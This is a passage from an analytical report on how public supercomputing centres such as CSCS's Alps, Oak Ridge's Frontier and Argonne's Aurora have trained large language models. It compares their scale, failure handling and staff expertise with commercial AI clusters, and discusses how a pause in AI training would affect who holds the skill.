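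Dash thought that training the 175-billion-parameter model to completion was realistic and that the largest model would take six months or more. The paper's figures are consistent with this. Training a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the measured speed per chip, all of Frontier would need about ten months, assuming nothing failed and efficiency held. The 3,072 chips in the test would need about 20 years.

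Dash and colleagues found that chips run much faster when each has at least one text sample per step. Frontier has more than 75,000 chips, so using the whole machine efficiently would also have required a batch of more than 75,000 samples. The largest batch they knew of in training an open model was equivalent to about 8,000. Much larger batches can stop a model from learning properly, and they named this as a major obstacle to using a large part of Frontier.

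Lockwood's *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* (2024) objected to headlines saying that Oak Ridge had trained such a model. He saw little in the recipe that AI companies did not already know. He was impressed that existing training software had run efficiently on a machine without Nvidia parts, apparently without extraordinary effort. He concluded that AMD's GPUs were on par with Nvidia's for training, and that Slingshot was as capable as InfiniBand.

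Lockwood also noticed that the paper left out storage, though he didn't expect it to be the biggest hurdle. Training does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it reads, and engineers can copy the data to the nodes' own disks beforehand. When the Swiss centre trained a model to completion with its data on shared storage, storage was one of its main problems.

### Early completed models

The BigScience project, an international collaboration of researchers, finished training the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022, before the Frontier tests. The run took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs in Jean Zay, a supercomputer at a public centre in France.

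Oak Ridge researchers, including Dash, also trained FORGE, a suite of language models for science, on Frontier. *Democratizing AI* (2025) lists it in a comparison of large training studies. On LUMI, which also has AMD GPUs, a team trained Aurora-M on 128 GPUs for 48 days, according to *Aurora-M* (2024). The model is not named after Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. The team continued training an existing model of about 15 billion parameters, and also had to adapt a version of Megatron to AMD's software.

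These runs lasted weeks or months, so their teams had to keep a job going. But 128 GPUs is about 1% of LUMI's total, too few to expose most of the problems that arise at larger scale. Other kinds of scientific models have run on similar machines. *AERIS* (2025) describes training an Earth-system model on Aurora and LUMI, and *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) reports 9.4 × 10²² FLOP for models of brain tissue on JUPITER, using up to 256 accelerators.

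### What broke when Alps trained Apertus

In 2025 the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained the language model Apertus on the centre's Alps supercomputer. Alps has 10,752 GH200 processors, the type JUPITER also uses, with four in each node and a Slingshot network connecting the nodes. The larger of Apertus's two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), puts that training at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs.

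The centre's engineers report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) that preparations began in 2024 and the core campaign took about eight months. Training ran from March to early August 2025, and the larger model's production run took roughly three of those months. Early runs restarted often, and their speed varied widely even with the same model and settings.

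Some nodes crashed during long jobs because of a timing bug in the Linux kernel that the GPU driver could trigger. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel the centre had validated for Alps still had the bug. The engineers put their own version of the fix into Nvidia's driver.

Training jobs ran out of memory on different nodes each time, and the failures seemed random. On a GH200, the CPU and GPU can use each other's memory, so Linux sometimes kept copies of recently read files in the GPU's memory and failed to clear them. The engineers cleared these copies before every job and rejected any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory available. Copies could still build up during a long run until Nvidia fixed the driver.

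A bug in one of Nvidia's software libraries crashed some processes at startup. It rarely appeared in small tests, but a job on thousands of GPUs almost always hit it. Coles and colleagues report a similar fault from a later stage of training, in which programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% at small scale and 78% on 256 nodes. These figures fit an independent 0.6% chance on each node, since 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ is about 0.79. A team testing on one node would see the fault about once in 170 attempts and might well ignore it.

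Collective operations slowed down as the number of nodes grew. Working with HPE, the engineers found that small control messages were travelling in the same traffic class as ordinary data and getting stuck in congestion. They changed the network software to put these messages in the right class, and the fix went into a public release. The short Frontier tests had not revealed this fault in Slingshot's software.

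Once these faults were under control, most of the remaining variation in speed came from interference by other users' jobs on the shared storage. The engineers moved the training data to solid-state drives and kept checkpoints on ordinary disks, which handle large continuous writes well. The problem came back when they trained the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, because it processed data faster.

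The centre's staff worked on the model's code too. The researchers had chosen an unusual activation function (a small calculation repeated throughout the model's layers) that stopped the training program from compiling in some software versions. CSCS engineers wrote a new version of the function for the GPU and made it about 20% faster. The researchers also had to remove a source of instability in the model's gradients before the job would scale to 4,096 GPUs.

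There were other interruptions too. A storm cut off the lake water that cools the machine, and work for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, competed for staff and machine time. Internet providers raised alarms when researchers used the centre's connection to check large numbers of websites, because the traffic looked like an attack.

### Keeping the job running for three months

CSCS gave the AI project its own section of Alps, with about 1,500 nodes and separate system software. Engineers could then change drivers and settings there without disturbing weather forecasts and simulations elsewhere on the machine. They also moved nodes in from other sections to meet the release deadline.

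The team kept Slurm as the scheduler. Each job ran for up to 48 hours and queued the next one, saving a final checkpoint shortly before its time ran out. Spare nodes were available in the same partition. The team expected a failure every few hours and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, an interval it chose with the square-root rule also used for simulations. At full speed on 4,096 GPUs, that was about every 24 minutes.

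Each GPU processed about 723 tokens a second at that scale, with 80% strong-scaling efficiency. At that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days. The Apertus report estimates that a realistic run would take about 90 days once the production software was ready, so roughly a third of the time would be lost to overheads such as failures and slow periods. Microsoft lost a tenth of its 510-hour run for MAI-Base-1, though the two teams may not count lost time in the same way.

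No single figure measures the staff effort. The paper by Coles and colleagues lists twelve authors at CSCS, three at HPE, one at Nvidia and others at universities. Engineers from the suppliers, HPE and Nvidia, helped find the causes of several faults, so the project is partly evidence of those companies' expertise.

### What carried over to the next campaign

Apertus 1.5 is the best available case of a public centre training large language models a second time. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same institutions trained both models further on Alps, adding images and audio. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,048 GPUs. Its main training stages took 734 hours and used about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, judging by the logged speeds.

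Experience from 2025 helped CSCS engineers train Apertus 1.5. Training on 256 nodes slowed about tenfold, but only when a job restarted from a checkpoint. The engineers traced this to a limit in the network software and resolved it faster because of their earlier diagnostic work. On larger jobs they avoided another slowdown by using a Slingshot feature that HPE had corrected during the first campaign. Most of the team had also stayed, with eleven of the twelve CSCS authors on the paper about the first campaign also appearing in the Apertus 1.5 report.

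Although the team was experienced and knew the machine, it spent the first weeks getting the software environment ready for large runs. An update to the system software had broken the way processes on different nodes find one another at startup, so the team moved more of the network software into its own containers. Every job now starts with a tool that tests the nodes and the links between them.

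In the biggest setback, the team discarded its first run of the smaller model because it had doubled the peak learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Small experiments had favoured the higher rate, but it did not work in the full run. The launch scripts had also missed much of the English, mathematics and programming text, which was scattered across personal directories. The text loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting text, eventually recovered, but the model's scores on separate tests did not. The machine did not cause these problems, and monitoring its nodes could not have caught them.

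Storage rules made for scientists also caused trouble when an automatic clean-up deleted part of the training data, which the team was able to regenerate. Downloading images from the web got the centre's shared internet address blacklisted, so the team had to stop and build a filter for dangerous sites.

The logs for the 70-billion-parameter model's main stages contain 101 segments, or a new one about every seven hours. Some breaks were planned. For about two weeks another project needed the whole machine, and training continued only at night and on weekends. Training's effective speed was about 30% below its sustained speed because of startups, checkpoints and stalls before failures.

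For comparison, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day run on an AI cluster using 6,144 GPUs, three times as many as the Alps job. The run recovered 103 times, typically in 9.7 minutes, and was productive 77% of the time, or about 83% excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. Per GPU-hour, the Alps job stopped about twice as often, but the planned stops account for some of the difference.

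### Training on Intel's GPUs

Apertus was trained on Nvidia GPUs, which most AI software is written for. Argonne's Aurora has Intel GPUs, so training there depends on software that far fewer people use. Argonne has its own language-model project, AuroraGPT, but a detailed account of training on Aurora comes from Intel. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) describe building their own training library and using it to train a family of models called Mula.

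They finished training two small models on 4 trillion tokens each, using 1,536 GPUs. One, Mula-7B-A1B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. About 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters are active per token, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/200 of the Apertus total.

The team compared this model with one of the same design that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on the same data. The Intel-trained model averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests, compared with 68.5% for the Allen Institute's model, and the two improved at a similar pace during training. That was good evidence that the new software computed correctly, which a speed test alone, like the one on Frontier, could not have shown.

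Much of the work went into speeding up training. The researchers combined the many small calculations of the sub-networks on each GPU, which made training the 7-billion-parameter model 1.71 times as fast. They also found that sending every token to all the GPUs sharing the sub-networks was faster than sending each token only where the model needed it. This increased traffic, but Intel's communication library handled the regular pattern much better.

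Their largest model had 220 billion parameters, and they ran it on up to 6,144 GPUs, about a tenth of Aurora. Training kept about 90% of its efficiency as the job grew from 32 to 1,024 nodes. They trained this model on 100 billion tokens, 2.5% as many as the small models, because they only wanted to test scaling.

The library also starts each job with spare nodes and restarts it automatically when a node fails. It checks for invalid numbers, which a faulty node can produce without crashing, and removes the node responsible. It alternates between two checkpoints, so a failure while saving one leaves the other intact. Loading the model on every GPU at once could hang Aurora's file system, so the software loads one copy and broadcasts it. The Swiss team had nearly the same problem during a later stage of Apertus and solved it the same way.

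This is weaker evidence about Argonne's staff than Apertus is about CSCS's, since Intel's researchers did the work and thanked Argonne for access and support. But it shows that large training jobs can run on a third make of GPU. On Frontier and Aurora, the companies that made the GPUs helped with the software or wrote it.

### The distance to commercial runs

| Run | Machine | Parameters | Accelerators | Length | Finished |
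|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Jean Zay | 176 billion | 384 | About 3.5 months | Yes |
| Oak Ridge test, 2023 | Frontier | 1 trillion | 1,536 | Under 2 hours | No |
| Aurora-M, 2024 | LUMI | 15 billion | 128 | 48 days | Yes |
| Apertus, 2025 | Alps | 70 billion | 2,048–4,096 | About 3 months | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | Alps | 70 billion | 2,048 | About 5 weeks of running time | Yes |
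| Mula-7B-A1B, 2026 | Aurora | 6.9 billion | 1,536 | 4 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Largest Mula model, 2026 | Aurora | 220 billion | Up to 6,144 | 100 billion tokens | No |

Apertus used by far the most computation of the finished runs, at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about two-thirds of the 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation above which European Union rules place extra duties on a model's developer. *EngGPT2* (2026) cites the same threshold and reports 5.7 × 10²² FLOP for its own model.

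Commercial developers had already trained models with far more compute than Apertus used. Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,000 H100 GPUs. That is more than five times the Apertus total, and Apertus came out more than a year later.

The gap between Apertus and a mid-sized commercial model is smaller. The main Apertus run used about 6 million GPU-hours, and Microsoft's run for MAI-Base-1 used about 4.2 million. Microsoft's newer GPUs do more work per hour, so its run probably involved more computation, but the two were of the same order of magnitude. A public centre could therefore train a model in 2025 at close to the scale a large company used for a new model in 2026, though the public centre took several times as long.

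The gap between Apertus and the largest runs is much wider. *MCCL* (2026) describes training on more than 10,000 accelerators for weeks or months as normal for models such as Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5, and reports that several companies are racing to build clusters of more than 100,000. Google has run a training job on more than 50,000 of its own accelerators, and OpenAI has trained on 50,000 GPUs. If 100,000 GPUs ran for 90 days at the per-GPU speed Alps achieved, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times the Apertus total.

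The public runs show that a scientific centre, with its suppliers' help, can keep one training job running for months on a few thousand accelerators. They are poor evidence about jobs ten or a hundred times larger, because faults can become more common with size. The software clash that was rare on one node and likely on 256 would be almost certain on 1,000. Other faults may appear only at sizes that no scientific centre has tried for more than a few hours.

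Recovery from failures would also have to change. If Alps had a failure every three hours on 4,096 GPUs, a job on 41,000 GPUs with the same failure rate per GPU would fail every 18 minutes, which is less than the 24 minutes between checkpoints. The teams on Alps and Aurora restarted the whole job after each failure. Meta, which expected a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, switched to a method that keeps the healthy GPUs working.

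## What does frontier training demand that scientific supercomputers do not exercise?

The Frontier supercomputer opened in May 2022 with 92% of the peak speed of the largest AI cluster then known, which Microsoft had built for GPT-4. By late 2026, the largest AI site had about 200 times Frontier's capacity. Scientific centres do not exercise some of the skills of frontier training because their machines are now relatively small, and they would not exercise others on machines of any size because their work is different.

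### The gap in scale

To compare old chips with new ones, the research group Epoch AI uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI divides the peak speed on 8-bit numbers of a site's chips by that of the H100, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The table shows Epoch AI's late-November 2026 estimates for the five largest AI sites, alongside two scientific machines.

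| Site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 7,283 | 1 |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 6 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 769,000 | 106 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 106 |
| Amazon New Carlisle (Project Rainier) | 818,000 | 112 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 1,019,000 | 140 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 203 |

A calculation that kept all of Colossus 2 busy for a day would take Frontier more than six months. But the table's unit is only a rough measure of size, as Epoch AI warns. Frontier's GPUs run no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit, while an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit. If every machine used 16-bit numbers, Frontier's 37,632 GPUs would match about 14,600 H100s, and the multiples in the table would roughly halve. The GPU count is Epoch AI's, based on an older node count than the one in the current user guide.

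El Capitan had 44% of the leading cluster's capacity when it started up in November 2024, according to Epoch AI, and now has about 3% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while a scientific machine stays much the same size until it is replaced.

However, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one training run does not necessarily use a whole data centre. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceX's own AI business, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic. The jobs that OpenAI's and Meta's engineers have described in detail used 75,000 and about 98,000 GPUs. El Capitan's 44,544 accelerators are within a factor of about two of those counts, although nobody has reported training a language model on all of them. Training Apertus used at most 4,096 GPUs.

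### What is missing because of size

**New hardware.** AI companies often start training on chips that nobody has yet used in production. Lockwood, who supported one such run at Microsoft, describes it in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), a talk to supercomputing specialists. The GPUs were among the first off the production line, and the processors, network cards and protocols were new too. Rare faults that factory tests had missed appeared once training began at scale. Some produced error messages that nobody had seen before, so no automatic tool could deal with them.

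Scientific centres do similar work when they install a flagship machine. The Swiss engineers who trained Apertus traced crashes to a kernel bug, a driver that mishandled memory and a fault in the network software. But a centre does this every few years, while AI companies do it almost continuously. Between October 2025 and November 2026, Colossus 2 grew by the equivalent of about two El Capitans a month. In a pause of several years, a scientific centre's staff might spend most of the time on a machine whose faults they already knew, and then have to restart frontier training on chips they had never used.

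**Round-the-clock staffing.** Lockwood says specialists have to watch a large training run day and night because the faults are new. Idle time is also very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion for every 1,000 MW of computing equipment, which implies roughly $32 billion for Colossus 2. Over an assumed five-year life, that is about $740,000 an hour, compared with about $14,000 an hour for Frontier, whose hardware cost about $600 million.

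A centre like Oak Ridge therefore has much less reason than a frontier lab to keep experts on call for a single job. The Apertus team came closer to doing this during its three-month run, but Apertus 1.5 had to give way to another project during the day for about two weeks. Lockwood knows few people who have staffed a months-long run and would do it again, so some of this skill may disappear even without a pause.

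Microsoft plans to train single models across data centres in different regions. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 1,000 kilometres apart. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, a thousand times the delay between two servers on the same switch.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle than the delay. Even if each site first sums its own gradients, the two sites must still combine their totals at every step. For a model with two trillion parameters and 32-bit gradients, each total is 8 terabytes. Exchanging them in five seconds would require 1.6 terabytes per second in each direction.

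The nearest scientific example of multi-site training is a project that trained one language model across three sites, sending work to whichever site would be free soonest. That is good practice with job queues, but it doesn't teach engineers to keep GPUs in distant cities synchronized.

### What is missing because the work is different

Frontier training requires engineers to keep the model from diverging. A run can look stable for weeks and then go wrong beyond repair. Lockwood lists flaws in the data, the model's design and the hardware as possible causes, and says they are very hard to predict.

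Model developers have their own methods for preventing this. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about progress in algorithms, lists several from Chinese models. Kimi K2, for example, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in prediction errors. Its developers modified the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model, so that it limits certain internal values before they can grow out of control.

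A centre that only runs simulations has no reason to learn such methods, but the Swiss centre had to learn some of them while training Apertus and Apertus 1.5.

Size also matters because some techniques help only in large runs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from a handful of changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. A team working below a compute cap could study these changes but not see their full effect.

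**Choosing the data.** Epoch AI also suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much code to include in the training text. Scientific centres are good at storing and moving large files, but that work doesn't teach their staff which text makes a better model.

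Teams can practise this by training a small model on each mixture and comparing the results, but such tests can mislead. The learning rate that spoiled the Apertus 1.5 run had looked better in small experiments.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch AI knows. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the software has to keep rescaling the numbers to fit that range. The nearest scientific practice is the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP, but its users can correct a rough answer in 64-bit arithmetic. Training has no exact answer to correct towards, so engineers have to judge from the model's progress whether rounding is harming training.

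Frontier's GPUs gain no speed from 8-bit numbers, so its users have little reason to try them. El Capitan's GPUs run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A team with chips like El Capitan's could learn a good deal about 8-bit computation on a few dozen accelerators during a pause.

**Reinforcement learning.** Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says this stage teaches models skills including solving science problems and writing code.

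In pretraining, every GPU does much the same work, but reinforcement learning divides different tasks among groups of GPUs. In the Microsoft job described earlier, more than five times as many GPUs generated answers as updated the model. If either group falls behind, the other may have to wait. Scientists who run thousands of simulations alongside an AI model within one allocation face a similar scheduling problem.

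Engineers who work on scientific supercomputers don't get practice writing the problems and grading programs for reinforcement learning, or noticing when a model scores well without solving the problem. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), reinforcement learning is probably harder to scale up than pretraining.

### Do the best models still need giant runs?

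Lockwood thinks the best models no longer need giant machines, and if he is right, the gap in size matters much less. His main example is GPT-4.5, the successor to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Microsoft spent billions on the cluster built to train it. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's standard model, and from that price Lockwood estimates that answering one prompt took about 120 GPUs, compared with eight for the standard model. OpenAI shut GPT-4.5 down in July.

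Meanwhile, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, to a much warmer reception. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older machine, because the two releases came close together and Microsoft had announced only one giant cluster. Epoch AI found that its index of model capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off.

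Lockwood now works at the storage company VAST. He concludes from profiles of about two dozen production training runs that developers prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days on moderately sized clusters. Short runs are less exhausting for staff, and if a model diverges, developers lose hours of work instead of weeks.

Scientific supercomputers might be large enough for runs like these. If El Capitan did as much work per H100-equivalent as Alps did, it could train the larger Apertus model again in about nine days.

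But a shorter run needs more GPUs to do the same work. In Lockwood's example, a month on 10,000 GPUs becomes three days on 100,000, more than any scientific machine has. The time saved would also be smaller in practice, because Apertus training kept only 80% of its efficiency at 4,096 GPUs. Lockwood describes the talk as a mixture of fact, extrapolation and editorial comment, and he gives no sizes for the runs he profiled.

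GPT-4.5 is also a weak test of whether size helps. Redwood Research thought it was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and that its reinforcement learning had probably not been very effective.

Companies have kept building giant sites, which Lockwood attributes mostly to sunk cost. Microsoft bought the Wisconsin site for Fairwater in 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared to show that bigger was better. Sunk cost explains newer projects less well. Epoch AI's records for Google's Goodnight site begin in May 2025, when no computers were running there, and Epoch expects the site to reach two million H100-equivalents by October 2027. Companies can also use such sites for reinforcement learning and for answering users' requests, so size alone doesn't prove that anyone intends to train one model on a whole site.

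The best evidence against Lockwood came six months after his talk, when Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in text it had not seen. A lower score is better.

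*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports an average loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

Most of that improvement was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to the scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

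Lockwood's account of the earlier years holds up quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact.

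The 2026 scores weaken the idea that pretraining could bring little further improvement. They don't show whether bigger runs caused the gains, because OpenAI did not publish how much computation went into training each model, and better data or algorithms could produce the same curve on the same machines. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks size played a part. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used spare computing capacity for several runs, each larger than the last. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, far longer than the hours or days in Lockwood's profiles.

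Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, to estimate how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining.

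If that half is what matters after a pause, a machine like El Capitan may already be large enough, and its staff would mainly lack experience with data, model stability and reinforcement learning. If the best models again come from months of pretraining on 100,000 GPUs, they would also need to learn to keep a job running through failures every few minutes, on a machine more than twice the size of their own.

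## Who holds the skill: the laboratories, the manufacturers or the cloud companies?

The people who keep exascale machines working have different employers. Oak Ridge's engineers run Frontier, but HPE built it and AMD designed its processors, so Oak Ridge depends on both companies when something goes wrong deep inside a chip or a switch. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle run far more hardware than any laboratory and have hired well-known people from scientific computing. A training pause would barely change the laboratories' daily work but would take away the cloud companies' most demanding customers.

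### How centres and manufacturers divide the work

Oak Ridge's laboratory staff work for a contractor, UT-Battelle, which manages the site for the US Department of Energy (OLCF, 2025). They look after the building, scheduler and storage, and support users. The manufacturers supply the hardware and the lowest layers of software, and maintain both under contract.

Fixing the hardest faults tends to take both laboratory staff and the manufacturers' engineers. CSCS, the Swiss centre that trained Apertus on its Alps supercomputer, needed HPE's help with slow collective communication between processors and Nvidia's help with a memory fault. Other centres have relied more on their suppliers. On Aurora, for example, Intel researchers wrote the training library.

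HPE sees more of these faults than any single centre. It built or helped to build six of the ten fastest machines on the June 2026 TOP500 list: El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora, Alps and two that belong to the Italian energy company Eni. A fix for one customer can reach the others, as the one for Alps did. Even with wide experience, HPE's engineers took months to explain the Slingshot errors on Australia's Setonix.

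Eni has some of this skill too. According to TOP500, its newest machine, HPC7, has the same design and processors as El Capitan and about a third of its Linpack speed. Eni's operators therefore get daily practice on almost the same hardware as El Capitan's staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory.

Manufacturers sometimes discontinue hardware that a centre still has to run. Lockwood describes Aurora's deployment and operation as fraught, and says Intel had cancelled its processors and nodes as products before Aurora entered production. Argonne's staff may now have as much daily experience with those chips as anyone. Little of what they know about the chips would help on another machine, but their years of diagnosing unfamiliar faults probably would.

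Lockwood also compares how the two industries take delivery of a new machine. Scientific centres traditionally require acceptance tests that can last a year and a statement of work that can run to a hundred pages. The biggest AI builders skip this and share responsibility with their suppliers for making the machine work. Lockwood thinks scientific centres do much the same in practice, and that Aurora's acceptance tests were theatre. If he is right, laboratory staff have had more practice at getting unfinished machines to work than their contracts suggest. His employer, VAST, sells storage to AI companies, so he has an interest in how laboratories buy their systems.

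### The known moves are mostly towards industry

Around 2023, Data Center Dynamics named three people whom Microsoft had hired from scientific computing. Lockwood came from NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in California. Steve Scott had been chief technology officer at Cray, the supercomputer company that HPE bought in 2019, and Dan Ernst had led Cray's exascale work. Cray designed Slingshot, the interconnect in Frontier and El Capitan. All three hires joined the group that built the infrastructure behind ChatGPT.

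Other staff have also moved from the laboratories to companies. Min Si and Pavan Balaji of Meta formerly worked at Argonne. Thomas Zacharia, who directed Oak Ridge when it installed Frontier, is now a senior vice president at AMD. He speaks for the company about its newest Oak Ridge machines in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026).

These are senior people whose careers are easy to follow, so they are a poor guide to what technicians and system administrators have done. Lockwood asks how many government researchers and architects have permanently left for every thousand GPUs the US puts on government land, but doesn't give a number.

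Lockwood has since left Microsoft himself, for VAST rather than a laboratory. He gave up hundreds of thousands of dollars in unvested stock and took a six-figure cut in annual base pay. His case is not direct evidence about laboratory salaries, but it gives an idea of what a cloud engineer may have to give up to leave. Companies release stock over several years partly to make leaving expensive.

Lockwood considered it a fair price for work he cared about more. He found passion for supercomputing much more common at scientific centres than at Microsoft, so some people might go back to a laboratory for less money, especially if a pause had ended the work they were hired to do. The laboratories would still need the budget to hire them, which depends on temporary programmes. The Exascale Computing Project, which paid for much of the scientific software on the first American exascale machines,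 ended in 2024.

Newcomers learn at companies, national laboratories and universities. At Microsoft, Lockwood met junior software engineers whom the company had put to work on supercomputers straight out of college, and who were desperate to find their footing. Argonne National Laboratory is installing a system called Janus to help develop a workforce in AI and scientific computing (*Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*). Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, reports that the Texas Advanced Computing Center opened Horizon, the most powerful academic supercomputer in the United States, to its first users in November. The National Science Foundation paid for it.

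### What cloud companies would still practise

Cloud companies would keep running big clusters through a pause. Microsoft's Eagle, part of its Azure cloud, was seventh on the June 2026 TOP500 list and still seventh in November. The ranking shows that Microsoft's engineers can run a demanding scientific benchmark across a large cloud cluster, but not how much science anyone does on Eagle. Around 2023, Microsoft told Data Center Dynamics that its standard public offering went up to 6,000 GPUs in one cluster, which is more than CSCS used to train Apertus.

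The cloud companies would also get far more practice at repair than any laboratory. Frontier loses four or five nodes a day. A company with 100,000 GPU servers that failed as often as those in Meta's 32,000-GPU training job would have about 230 failures a day. At that volume, engineers have to automate the testing, removal and return of servers.

Cloud companies would be under less pressure to repair servers quickly during a pause in training, though. Nidhi Chappell, who ran Microsoft's AI infrastructure group, told Data Center Dynamics that cloud companies traditionally ran many independent jobs and could take some servers out of service without much harm. A training job that runs nonstop for months needs all of its servers, so her team had to redesign its repair process to bring them back faster. During a pause, most of the remaining work, including serving existing AI models, would again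 consist of many smaller jobs.

Network staff would be in a similar position. According to Lockwood, cloud servers connect to a front-end network for ordinary cloud services and a fast back-end network like a supercomputer's. The front-end network would stay busy. The back-end network would still need repairs, but engineers would seldom see tens of thousands of GPUs use it at once, since even GPT-4.5 needed only an estimated 120 GPUs to answer a prompt.

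Storage would change less. Cloud companies would still store customers' data if AI training stopped, and Lockwood says that GPU clusters built for AI have tens of terabytes of solid-state storage in each node. Those drives would remain, but without training jobs few customers would write checkpoints to them from thousands of nodes at once.

The engineers might not stay on the same work. Lockwood describes Microsoft employees whom a colleague called "survivors". When the company cancels their product, they move to another and give it their full attention, so someone who wrote code for Windows updates might go on to coordinate supercomputer maintenance. This makes the company adaptable, but it also means that a pause could scatter a training team across other products within weeks, without anyone leaving the company. A scientific centre has fewer unrelated products to move people to.

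### AI customers compete with science for the same experts

Lockwood says expertise in supercomputing and AI is finite and usually goes to AI customers. An hour he spent with a scientific customer usually took an hour from a much more profitable AI customer. His job at Microsoft was to keep large training runs going, so he prepared many of his talks to scientists at night, at weekends and on holiday.

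AI companies also pay more for machines. Lockwood recalls an AI company that rented a cloud cluster much like one the Department of Energy had bought, with a similar number of the same GPUs. Both paid roughly the same price, but the Department got a machine it could keep, with three years of maintenance, while the company got exclusive use for one year. Lockwood concludes that the cluster was worth up to three times as much to the company, and says that large AI deals all look like this.

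A pause on training would free some of those experts, but science might not gain much, because the high prices AI companies pay can subsidize low prices for laboratories. In Lockwood's example, an AI company pays $1 billion for a machine that costs the provider $330 million. The provider can then sell an identical machine to a laboratory at cost and still reach its target of a 50% margin overall. Without the AI customer, that discount would be harder to justify.

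The freed GPUs might not go to scientists either. Lockwood writes that Microsoft's chief executive had said the company was turning away customers who only wanted to rent GPU clusters, because it could earn more by using the same GPUs to answer AI users' requests. If a pause left existing models in service, that choice would be as attractive as before, and perhaps more so. The cloud companies would keep the hardware and their staff would know it well, but few of them would be running one job across all of it.

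In July 2025, Lockwood thought that scientific centres had missed their chance to work with cloud companies. They were copying cloud technology into their own machines, as CSCS did on Alps, but none was making substantial use of commercial clouds. Three months later, the Department of Energy announced several machines that it would build with Oracle.

### The laboratories' new machines

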